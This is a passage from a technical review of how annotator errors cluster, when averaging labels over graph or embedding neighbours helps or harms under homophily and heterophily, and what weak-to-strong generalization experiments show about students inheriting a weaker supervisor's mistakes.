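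The F-statistic grows with the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of how strong the clustering is. PubMed and CiteSeer have nearly the same value, but the average gap is 14 points in PubMed and 71 in CiteSeer. PubMed has almost 20,000 papers, enough to make small differences statistically clear. Thapaliya and colleagues regard PubMed as the one dataset where errors come close to depending on class alone. The average gap, however, tends to be too large when clusters contain few examples.

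The last column is more relevant to whether averaging would do harm. In 11 of the 60 clusters, the language model's most common label differed from the most common true class, which shows that a wrong label can be the most common one across a large region. But these clusters are broad, and on average only 63–80% of a cluster's examples belong to its main class, so the column doesn't predict how a vote among 15 close neighbors would turn out.

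GPT-5.4-mini, a newer annotator, labeled about 77% of DBLP and 74% of WikiCS correctly, compared with 69% and 67% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It was no better on the other three datasets. Thapaliya and colleagues report that its errors remained uneven on CiteSeer and WikiCS, but they give no new F-statistics. Their evidence is mainly that a correction method designed for clustered errors still helped.

### Treating agreement as reliability

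That method, CANE, estimates where the annotator is reliable without using any trusted labels. The language model labels 50 examples per class. For each example $v$ in the first 40% of these, CANE calculates the share of neighbors with the same label:

$$a_v = \frac{m_v}{n_v} .$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of labeled examples that are linked to $v$ in the graph or close to it in the embedding space, and $m_v$ is the number of those that the language model gave the same label as $v$. The estimated reliability $T$ of a label in a cluster is the average of $a_v$ over the examples in that cluster with that label.

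CANE then trains a graph neural network, which combines information from linked examples, and adds the network's confident predictions to the training labels, requiring more confidence where $T$ is low. Finally, it replaces an existing label with the network's prediction if the share of labeled neighbors that support the prediction exceeds $0.5 + 0.5\,T$. A label with an estimated reliability of 0.2 changes if more than 60% of those neighbors support the change, while one with a reliability of 0.8 needs more than 90%.

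Thapaliya and colleagues logged 4,787 label changes by CANE across the five datasets and two types of network. Of these, 56.8% corrected a label, 23.0% overwrote a correct label, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another. CANE corrected more labels than it spoiled in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Neighbors can evidently help to correct labels even when errors cluster, at least if the method also uses a trained network and requires strong support for a change.

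The reliability estimates added only about half a percentage point to the final accuracy. A simpler measure of how much the network's confidence varied within each cluster worked equally well for deciding which new labels to admit.

The researchers acknowledge that estimating reliability from agreement can fail badly where neighbors share a mistake. In one Cora cluster, 96% of the papers belonged to a single class, and GPT-3.5-turbo labeled none of them correctly. The neighbors agreed almost unanimously, so CANE overestimated how reliable the labels were, a real case of the poodle annotator's error. Cora had the lowest F-statistic of the datasets, so a modest F-statistic doesn't rule out a cluster in which every label is wrong.

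On average, neighbors agreed more with correct labels than with wrong ones. The difference was large on CiteSeer, at 79% versus 25%, but small on DBLP, at 55% versus 41%. On PubMed, 67% of a mislabeled paper's neighbors had the same label as the paper. Some of those neighbors may be mislabeled too, and others may be labeled correctly, but a vote would tend to keep the paper's wrong label in either case.

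### Comparing a language model's errors with simpler noise

Kim and colleagues measured how much damage such errors do in BeGIN, a benchmark of ten graphs. GPT-4o-mini labeled each graph from its text. The researchers then made five artificial sets of labels with the same share of mistakes. Two used uniform and pair noise. The other three chose mistakes based on an example's links, its features or a trained network's confidence.

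In History, a graph of books, 32% of the labels were wrong. A graph neural network trained on each set reached the following accuracy.

| Training labels for History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 83.2% |
| Uniform noise | 82.4% |
| Feature-based noise | 82.4% |
| Link-based noise | 81.7% |
| Confidence-based noise | 81.5% |
| Pair noise | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini's mistakes | 66.5% |

Uniform noise lowered performance by less than one percentage point, while the language model's mistakes lowered it by almost 17, although both sets had the same number of wrong labels. The language model's mistakes lowered performance the most on seven of the ten graphs, and pair noise did so on the other three.

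Kim and colleagues also generated each kind of noise ten times on Cora-ML, a graph of research papers. With uniform noise, every paper was about equally likely to be mislabeled each time. But the language model mislabeled the same papers repeatedly, so averaging several of its answers to the same question would leave many of its mistakes uncorrected.

These results fit clustered errors, but they don't prove that the repeatedly mislabeled papers are neighbors. Kim and colleagues offer a partly different explanation, that the model's mistakes fall in a few plausible classes instead of spreading over all of them. They found that accuracy was lower when the wrong labels were more concentrated in this way. But pair noise is even more concentrated and did less damage on most graphs, so the location of the mistakes must matter too.

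### Systematic errors are not always clustered

Several papers from 2026 distinguish systematic errors from random ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives consistently misclassifying certain topics as an example of systematic error. Such topic-specific errors will cluster in any embedding that groups texts by topic, but other systematic errors may not.

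Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error that annotator $i$ makes on example $j$ on occasion $t$ into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt} .$$

- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the example. Errors from this source cluster if difficult examples resemble one another.
- $\rho_i$ covers the annotator's lasting habits and gaps in knowledge. Where these errors fall depends on which examples the annotator receives.
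- $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers temporary causes, such as fatigue. These errors should be scattered unless the annotator works through similar examples in one sitting.

The second part suggests why a single language model may be a riskier supervisor than a crowd. Wei and colleagues assigned images to workers at random, so any one worker's habits affected images all over the embedding space. When one language model labels the whole dataset and misinterprets a topic, it will probably mislabel many texts on that topic. Using several models helps only partly, because language-model judges make many of the same errors, as Hossain and colleagues found.

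Some evidence suggests that a model's mistakes are also less varied than people's. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared errors in mathematical solutions and found that language models' errors formed tighter, better-separated clusters in an embedding space than people's did. These are errors in reasoning rather than in labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use the same two words differently. They call an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task, and random if it is specific to the model. To separate the two, they had two graduate students label some of the same material. If people make a certain type of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the part they attribute to the task is

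$$\frac{h}{h+m}\, m .$$

In four education tasks, GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5, but the task-driven part of the error rate changed by less than one percentage point. The formula partly produces this result. Suppose people are wrong 30% of the time and a better model lowers the AI error rate from 40% to 30%. The task-driven part falls from 17.1% to 15%, so about eight of the ten points count as model-specific, whatever the real cause.

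A study may call a model's errors random even when they come from misunderstanding one topic. Those errors would cluster in an embedding organized by topic, so developers can't assume that averaging will remove errors just because a study calls them random.

Ambiguity may explain some errors that people and models share. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and that the models disagreed more with one another on those texts. If those texts were similar to one another, the errors would cluster, but the study doesn't report whether they were.

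### Why synthetic noise favors averaging

Much of the evidence for averaging comes from experiments in which researchers flip labels uniformly at random, which makes neighbors' errors independent. These experiments can show how quickly averaging cancels errors and whether it mixes up classes, but they can't show how averaging spreads a mistake that neighbors share.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest how much easier synthetic noise can be than human error. On the hard version of CIFAR-10N, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy with human labels. Accuracy was 9.0 points higher with synthetic labels that had the same transition matrix. Since both sets confused classes at the same rates, the difference must come from which images were mislabeled. Networks also memorized the human mistakes more easily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading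 images.

The difference was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100N, and some methods showed little or none. ELR, which keeps a model close to its early predictions, did 1.6 points better with the human labels of the hard CIFAR-10N set than with the synthetic ones. Human noise is therefore harder for many training methods, but not all.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found a similar difference in text. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, they added real annotators' mistakes to existing datasets and found them harder to detect than synthetic ones. They recommend human mistakes over synthetic ones for evaluation.

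Noise that depends on the example isn't necessarily realistic either. A common method chooses each example's wrong label by multiplying its features by random vectors. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) argues that such noise may not resemble medical experts' mistakes, and bases its noise on a model's predictions and uncertainty instead. BeGIN's confidence-based noise is similar, but on most graphs it did much less damage than the language model's mistakes. Islam and colleagues found that labels from their degraded photographs were closer to human disagreement than those from another synthetic method, especially when the degradation was mild.

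### Clustering depends on the embedding

The same mistakes can cluster in one embedding and scatter in another. Suppose a supervisor flags every harmless comment about border control as hostile, and these make up 20% of all harmless comments.

- If the embedding groups comments by topic, the neighbors of a border-control comment are mostly about border control too. They have the same wrong label, and a vote changes nothing.
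- If the embedding groups comments by tone and ignores the topic, harmless comments on all topics are mixed together. Each neighbor then has a 20% chance of a wrong label, and a vote among 15 neighbors is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

The best embedding for averaging would distinguish the true classes and leave out whatever misled the supervisor, but developers rarely know in advance what that is. The supervisor's own embedding may be a poor choice because it probably represents the features that led to the mistakes. This matters when a weaker model supplies the labels and a stronger model supplies the embeddings.

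Wei and colleagues measured clustering in the embedding of a network trained on correct labels, while Thapaliya and colleagues used one trained without labels. Both found clustering, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one type of training, although the datasets and supervisors also differed. When Thapaliya and colleagues formed the clusters from the original text features instead, CANE's accuracy changed by less than one point, but they did not report F-statistics for those clusters.

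Errors that a person would group together may not be close together in an embedding. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, study such groups of errors in models that detect toxic comments, which may do poorly on comments about a particular demographic group. They look for these groups by combining an embedding with a few human judgments about which errors belong together. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that popular image embeddings, including those from the image-and-text model CLIP, mix many attributes, which makes it hard to group images by the attribute relevant to a task.

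### Preference and safety labels

There is less evidence for judgments about whether a text is harmful and for preferences between two answers, both of which are used as labels to train chatbots. Studies of these labels mostly measure how often annotators disagree. They seldom measure whether the mistakes fall on similar examples, partly because the true label is hard to establish.

The closest evidence on harm comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers and language models judged whether German TikTok comments about immigration were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on 56–69% of comments in the most contested topic clusters and on over 90% in the clearest ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and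 30.2% when asked a single combined question. With the combined question, it flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, so the wording of the prompt affected which topics had more errors. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, flagged too many comments on the same topics even with two questions.

Other studies of safety labels find many conflicts but do not locate them in an embedding. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of language models. It found two systematic kinds of human failure, one of which was treating categories of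 harm as mutually exclusive when several applied. Such errors might well cluster among conversations with the same combination of harms, but the study did not test this.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Two other papers build into their methods the assumption that errors depend on the example, but they don't measure where real annotators' mistakes fall. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed preference from features of the text, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers who make more mistakes when the two options are similar.

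How much harm a cluster of errors does depends on their cause. If annotators guess when two answers are about equally good, the share of wrong labels approaches half but should not exceed it, so averaging would help slowly but rarely do net harm. A shared bias toward the worse answer can push the share above half. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions instead of balancing out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

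## Do neighbors share the true label?

Averaging over neighbors can damage labels even when the supervisor makes no errors. If most of an example's neighbors belong to another class, their correct labels outweigh the example's own.

### A graph where averaging flips every label

In dating networks, most links join people of opposite genders, as Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*. Suppose that every link does, and that each person is correctly labeled with one of two genders. Replacing each person's label with the average of their neighbors' labels then flips every label, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero. A second round of averaging restores the original labels.

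Giving the neighbors a share of less than one half prevents the flip, but averaging still lowers confidence in the labels. If everyone has the same number of links, the repeated averaging of Zhou and colleagues converges to a probability of $1/(1+\alpha)$ for the true class, where $\alpha$ is the neighbors' share. This is 0.83 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.5025 for $\alpha = 0.99$. A low-pass filter weakens these labels more than any others because they change across every link.

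### The error after one round

Most graphs fall between this extreme and perfect homophily. Cheng and colleagues derive the error for these cases. They assume two classes, coded 0 and 1, and a supervisor that mislabels each example with probability $e$. Each example has $d$ neighbors, each of which shares its true class with probability $p$.

Take an example whose true label is 0. A neighbor contributes a 1 in two cases: it shares the example's class and the supervisor mislabeled it, or it belongs to the other class and the supervisor labeled it correctly. The probability that a neighbor's label is wrong for this example is therefore

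$$q = pe + (1-p)(1-e) .$$

After one round, the expected value of the new label is $(1-\alpha)e + \alpha q$. The true value is 0, so the expected squared error is the square of this mean plus the variance:

$$\bigl[(1-\alpha)e + \alpha q\bigr]^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 e(1-e) + \frac{\alpha^2}{d}\,q(1-q) .$$

The second term is the variance from the example's own label, and the third is the variance from its neighbors' labels. Examples of class 1 have the same error by symmetry.

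Without averaging ($\alpha = 0$), the expression reduces to $e$. With full averaging ($\alpha = 1$) and many neighbors, only $q^2$ remains, so averaging lowers the squared error if $q < \sqrt{e}$. For $e = 0.2$, $q = 0.8 - 0.6p$ must be below 0.447, so $p$ must exceed about 0.59. This threshold rises to about 0.62 with 15 neighbors and 0.68 with five.

The share of neighbors in the example's class, $p$, must also be higher when the supervisor is more accurate, because averaging then has fewer errors to remove and more correct labels to spoil. With many neighbors, $p$ must exceed 0.73 if the supervisor mislabels 10% of examples and 0.81 if it mislabels 5%. If the supervisor makes no mistakes, full averaging increases the squared error unless every neighbor shares the example's class.

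Squared error can be misleading because it can fall simply when labels become less extreme. A vote among many neighbors is right when $q$ is below one half, which happens when $p$ is above one half, provided $e$ is below one half. At $e = 0.2$ and $p = 0.55$, full averaging makes the majority label right for every example, yet squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.22. At $e = 0.3$ and $p = 0.45$, squared error falls from 0.30 to 0.27, even though the majority label becomes wrong for every example.

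The formula also assumes that neighbors' labels are independent, so it describes scattered errors. If any two neighbors' labels have correlation $r$, the squared error with many neighbors is $q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$ instead of $q^2$. With $r = 0.25$ and $e = 0.2$, $p$ must exceed 0.71 instead of 0.59.

### Homophily varies within a graph

The formula gives every example the same $p$, but in real graphs $p$ varies between examples. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of examples at random and the average homophily is 0.8. If four in five of each example's neighbors share its class, a vote among many neighbors corrects every error. But if four fifths of the examples have only neighbors of their own class and the rest have only neighbors of other classes, the vote mislabels all of the remaining fifth, so the error rate stays at 20%.

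Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) measured this unevenness in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*. In PubMed, a citation network of medical papers in three classes, an average of 79% of a paper's neighbors share its class, but for 13.7% of papers the share is below a quarter. The other two classes then make up over three quarters of the neighbors, so at least one of them outnumbers the paper's own class. A vote among all neighbors would therefore mislabel at least 13.7% of PubMed papers even if every label started out correct. In ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, the average share is 64%, and the share is below a quarter for 17.9% of papers.

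Differences between graphs are larger still. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 common datasets, with average node homophily from 0.92 for a network of physicists who write papers together to 0.05 for a graph of words from a Wikipedia article. Seven are above 0.7 and eight are below 0.4. The threshold of 0.59 doesn't apply directly to these datasets, because all have at least three classes and disagreeing neighbors may split their votes. Graphs with similar averages can also have different distributions of node homophily. Squirrel and Wisconsin, two networks of web pages, average 0.19 and 0.17, but most of Wisconsin's pages have almost no neighbors of their own class, while the values for Squirrel's pages are more spread out.

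A test set's homophily affects how researchers should read the results. Jami and colleagues kept the model fixed and drew different random test sets from the same graph. Differences in homophily explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and model.

### Raising homophily artificially

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of homophily using two graphs where it is low. Chameleon links Wikipedia pages, which the model must classify by traffic, and Actor links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. Only 23% of the links in Chameleon and 22% in Actor join examples of the same class. The researchers randomly replaced links between classes with an equal number of links within classes, and added label noise of up to 60%.

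Accuracy rose with homophily at every noise level for all four methods tested, including plain label propagation. With high homophily and 60% noise, label propagation was more accurate than on the original graph with no noise. At that noise level, it sometimes beat the three neural methods, two of which were designed for noisy labels.

The experiment shows how much the links matter, but developers could not copy it because the researchers used the true labels to choose the new links. Each added link therefore revealed that two examples shared a class. The researchers also placed the noise at random, which favors averaging when linked examples share a class.

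### Rebuilding the graph

R²LP, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, tries to raise homophily without knowing all the true labels. Each round has four steps.

1. Build a new graph by finding weights with which each example's embedding can be approximated from the embeddings of the others. This step draws on the examples' features, the original links and the trusted labels.
2. Train a graph neural network on the trusted labels and predict a label for every example.
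3. Average the trusted labels, the noisy labels and the predictions over the new graph, with a separate weight for each kind. To save time, the method approximates full propagation with a single step.
4. Move the most confidently corrected labels to the trusted set.

After 10 to 20 rounds, a final network trains on the enlarged trusted set. On Chameleon with 20% noise, the share of links that join nodes of the same class rose from 0.23 in the original graph to 0.54 after five rounds and 0.58 after fifteen.

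The researchers compared R²LP with other methods on ten datasets. The table gives test accuracy on five of them with 40% "flip" noise, another name for pair noise. LPM also propagates labels but uses only the original links. R²LP takes its method of rebuilding the graph from GloGNN, which does not correct labels.

| Dataset | Links within a class | LPM | GloGNN | R²LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 81% | 84.0% | 77.6% | 85.0% |
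| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 23% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
| Actor (actors) | 22% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 21% | 70.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| snap-patents (patents) | 7% | 48.4% | 38.7% | 55.9% |

At this noise level, R²LP was the most accurate method on all ten datasets except Chameleon. It beat LPM by one point on Cora, where the original links are already good, and by two to twelve points on the other four.

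These results depend partly on trusted labels. The researchers kept the labels of 10% of the examples correct and marked those examples as trusted in the method's input. They repeated the test without trusted labels only on Cora and Chameleon.

| Flip noise | Cora, with trusted labels | Cora, without | Chameleon, with trusted labels | Chameleon, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.9% | 85.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
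| 40% | 85.0% | 76.2% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| 60% | 82.5% | 46.6% | 57.5% | 42.9% |

Trusted labels made little difference at 20% noise but were essential at 60%, because at that level the wrong label wins the vote in every class, no matter how homophilous the graph is. With 60% uniform noise, accuracy on Cora without trusted labels was 78.9%. In the twelve tests without trusted labels, R²LP ranked first in seven and second in four.

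The Chameleon results also need caution because Platonov and colleagues found that 1,387 of the dataset's 2,277 pages are duplicates, with the same traffic and outgoing links as another page. Copies of one page appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by matching them. When the researchers removed the duplicates, GloGNN's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 25.9%, below the 36.7% of a network that ignored the links. Cheng and colleagues used the version with duplicates. A rebuilt graph may link the copies to one another, which would raise its homophily without linking different pages of the same class.

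### Why graph neural networks can cope with heterophily

Graph neural networks also average over neighbors, yet some do well on heterophilous graphs. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a graph in which every link joins a blue example to an orange one. Blue examples have the feature 0 and orange ones have the feature 1. A graph convolutional network, the standard type, averages the neighbors' features, which gives blue examples a 1 and orange ones a 0. The values have swapped but still separate the classes perfectly. During training, the network's classifier learns that 1 now means blue.

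Plain label averaging has no such step. On the same graph, reversing every averaged label would make them all correct. But averaging always labels an example "orange" if most of its neighbors are labeled "orange". Only a method that compares neighbors' labels with examples' own labels can learn that the rule should be the opposite.

The difference also shows in the mathematics. Ma and colleagues analyze a random graph with two classes whose features follow overlapping bell curves. In the notation used above, they prove that averaging the features makes a linear classifier more accurate when the number of neighbors satisfies

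$$d > \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} .$$

The condition is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. Two neighbors are enough if 90% of links join examples of the same class, and also if only 10% do. At 60% or 40%, an example needs more than 25 neighbors, and at 50% no number is enough. A trained classifier can therefore use neighbors that usually belong to a different class from the example, which would mislead a vote.

The network's accuracy depends on whether examples of the same class have similar neighborhoods and examples of different classes have different ones. To test this, Ma and colleagues added links between papers of different classes to the Cora citation graph. When the new links followed a fixed pattern for each class, accuracy first fell and then recovered. It reached 86%, higher than on the original graph, when only a quarter of the links joined papers of the same class. When they placed the new links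 at random, accuracy kept falling.

On real graphs, the network beat a model that ignored links on Chameleon (68.0% versus 48.1%) and Squirrel (54.5% versus 31.7%), but it lost to that model on four other heterophilous graphs, including Actor. Chameleon and Squirrel both contain duplicate nodes. In tests by Platonov and colleagues without the duplicates, the network led by only about four points on Chameleon and three on Squirrel. They also built new heterophilous datasets, on which standard networks nearly always beat those designed for heterophily.

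*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) gives two examples in which homophily, the tendency of links to join examples of the same class, fails to predict whether a graph neural network will succeed. In the first, every link joins opposite classes and all examples have identical features, but a network that sums over neighbors can still classify every example because those in different classes have different numbers of links. In the second, an example's class depends on whether it is more than five links from a certain point. Most links join examples of the same class, but a network that only uses information from a few links away cannot solve the task. Averaging correct labels over neighbors would work well on this second graph, except near the boundary between classes, so homophily is a better guide to label averaging than to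 graph neural networks.

Training does not solve the problem of uneven homophily. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that a graph convolutional network does best on examples that fit the more common pattern in its graph. On mostly homophilous graphs, models that see only an example's own features often beat it on examples with few same-class neighbors. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the majority pattern.

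Ness and colleagues dispute part of that explanation. When they changed links to make examples more homophilous, the networks became more accurate even in graphs where homophilous examples were rare, so rarity alone can't explain the difficulty. They also found that the networks' embeddings often still contained the information needed to classify the hard examples. Retraining only the final layer recovered more than 70% of the possible improvement in eight of the 17 combinations of model and dataset where the comparison was meaningful, and retraining the whole classification head did so in 13. The retraining often reduced accuracy on the other examples, and it used true labels to identify the hard ones.

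### Averaging with a compatibility matrix

Label propagation can also use the fact that neighbors differ, if it has a description of how they differ. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines a class-compatibility matrix $H$ for this purpose:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of links from class } i \text{ to class } j}{\text{number of links from class } i} .$$

Its example is an online marketplace where fraudsters link mainly to accomplices and honest users, and rarely to one another. Suppose 70% of accomplices' links go to fraudsters, 20% to honest users and 10% to other accomplices. If all of an account's neighbors are accomplices, plain averaging labels it an accomplice. With the matrix, each neighbor instead contributes a 70% probability of "fraudster".

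One round of averaging changes from $f \leftarrow Pf$ to $f \leftarrow PfH$, where $P$ holds the link weights and $f$ the soft labels. On a graph where all links join opposite classes, $H$ swaps the two classes and every correct label stays correct. *Simplifying Node Classification on Heterophilous Graphs with Compatible Label Propagation* (2022) builds a propagation method on this idea. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes several neural networks that learn $H$, and cites work that attributes other networks' success on heterophilous graphs to learning $H$ implicitly.

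If the matrix is estimated from the supervisor's labels, the supervisor's mistakes distort it. Suppose that there are two equally large classes, that 10% of links join examples of the same class, and that the supervisor mislabels 20% of examples at random. The given labels will then match on about 36% of links, because a single mistake on a cross-class link makes its ends match. The estimated matrix still correctly shows that most links join different classes, but it puts their share at about 64% instead of 90%.

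A single matrix also cannot describe a graph whose pattern changes from place to place. If half of the examples link only to their own class and the other half only to the opposite class, each entry of a two-class matrix is about 0.5. Propagation with this matrix makes both classes about equally likely for every example, although each half of the graph would be easy to label with its own rule. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) makes the same point about homophily scores, which can hide a mixture of opposite neighborhoods because they are averages.

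### Right and wrong answers in an embedding

A neighbor graph built from embeddings connects examples whose embeddings are close together. Text embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording, which suits a task such as sorting books by subject. But when each example is a question with a proposed answer, and the label marks whether the answer is correct, neighbors can have opposite true labels. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" are nearly identical sentences, but only the first is correct.

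Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how close such pairs are. They took correct answers, changed only the key fact in each, and compared the two versions with a general-purpose sentence encoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. In a language model's internal embeddings, contradictory answers with the same ending had an average similarity of 0.87.

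Hoche and colleagues did not count how many of an answer's nearest neighbors share its label, so the following point about averaging is an inference. Suppose a dataset includes one right and one wrong answer to each question, and each answer's nearest neighbor is the other answer to the same question. Copying the nearest neighbor's label would then flip every label, as in the dating network.

When each question has one right and three wrong answers, the right answer's three nearest neighbors are the wrong answers to the same question, and each wrong answer has two wrong neighbors and one right one. A vote among the three neighbors therefore labels all four answers "incorrect". Accuracy is still 75%, but every right answer is mislabeled. Soft averaging gives the right answer a score of 0 and each wrong answer 1/3, so the right answer ranks last.

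If the dataset has only one answer per question, the neighbors are answers to other questions on the same topic. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the embedding does not reflect correctness. Then $p$ is 0.5, and full averaging pushes every label toward 0.5, whatever label the supervisor gave.

Real embeddings ignore correctness to varying degrees. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) used embedding similarity to detect answers that a language model had made up. On the Natural Questions dataset, this separated made-up answers from faithful ones with no false alarms. On HaluEval, whose wrong answers are more plausible, the false-alarm rate was 100%.

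*I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024) gives an example that favors averaging. In the internal embeddings of LLaMA-2-7B, correct answers had an average similarity of 0.85 to other correct answers, while false answers averaged 0.59 to the correct ones. But the prompts included a passage of relevant knowledge, so the embeddings may reflect whether an answer fitted the passage.

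*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) provides a more direct test, comparing 992 student exam solutions using nine embedding methods. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have similar scores, but the relationship was modest, and clusters mixed good solutions with bad ones. The paper's experiments on artificial data suggest that surface features influence the embeddings more than the underlying physics does.

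An embedding can contain information about correctness even if distances in it mostly reflect topic. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognize true statements from a language model's internal embeddings, then applied them to the model's answers to questions. About 55% of all answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the classifier accepted and, by subtraction, about 20% of those it rejected. Distances can obscure this information because they add up differences in every direction, while a classifier can use only the few directions related to correctness.

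Developers can also train the embedding itself. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away, which improved estimates of a model's uncertainty in 120 of 126 tests. The training needed correctness labels, which they got from another language model that could see reference answers. *Focus On Facts* (2026) also trained an embedding to respond to factual changes, but found that two texts naming the same people and things could still be close together when one misstated how they were related.

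## Does averaging help when the supervisor is a weaker model?

Averaging can make a language model's labels more accurate, but there is little evidence that a stronger model learns much more from the averaged labels. In the few direct tests, the stronger model gained at most about two percentage points, and it often did worse. A strong model already corrects some of its supervisor's mistakes during ordinary training, so averaging helps only if it removes mistakes the strong model wouldn't have corrected anyway.

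### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard experiment. The OpenAI team wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they studied an analogy in which a small model takes the person's place.

1. Fine-tune a small model on trusted labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those weak labels.
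3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on trusted labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}} .$$

A student that is as good as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would if trained on trusted labels has a PGR of 1. A student worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

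A student can have a lower PGR than another and still be more accurate. In one test, AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two students. The smaller student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The larger one reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. Recovery was much lower for reward modeling, where the model predicts which chatbot answers people prefer.

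### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested how the type of supervisor error affects the student when the number of errors is fixed. They used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers, and took embeddings of the questions from a mid-sized model. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor used only the first $k$ numbers in each embedding. The student used all of them, so it could copy the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the rest.

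| Errors in the weak labels | Can the student imitate them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes | Fully | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same accuracy | Not at all | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's own mistakes plus random flips | Partly | Student close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

As an example of the last row, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the researchers then flip a fifth of its labels at random. That leaves 62% of the labels correct. The student would get back to about 70%, because it would filter out the flips but keep the supervisor's own mistakes.

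The researchers then fine-tuned whole models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. In one set they mislabeled the longest prompts, in another the shortest, and in others the examples where a strong model was least confident or where it was most confident in the right answer. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the long-prompt errors quickly. They often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random flips, but when the errors came from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then began to copy them.

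In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence stating the weak label to every prompt, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

This matches the condition Li and Cai derive, in which a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In two of their cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

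In the main experiments, the strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for superhuman models, because they would probably be very good at imitating people.

### Imitable errors and clustered errors

The random flips are scattered errors by construction. Errors that a student can imitate will often be clustered, because a linear classifier gives similar scores to examples that are close together. But errors can be imitable without being clustered, or clustered without being imitable.

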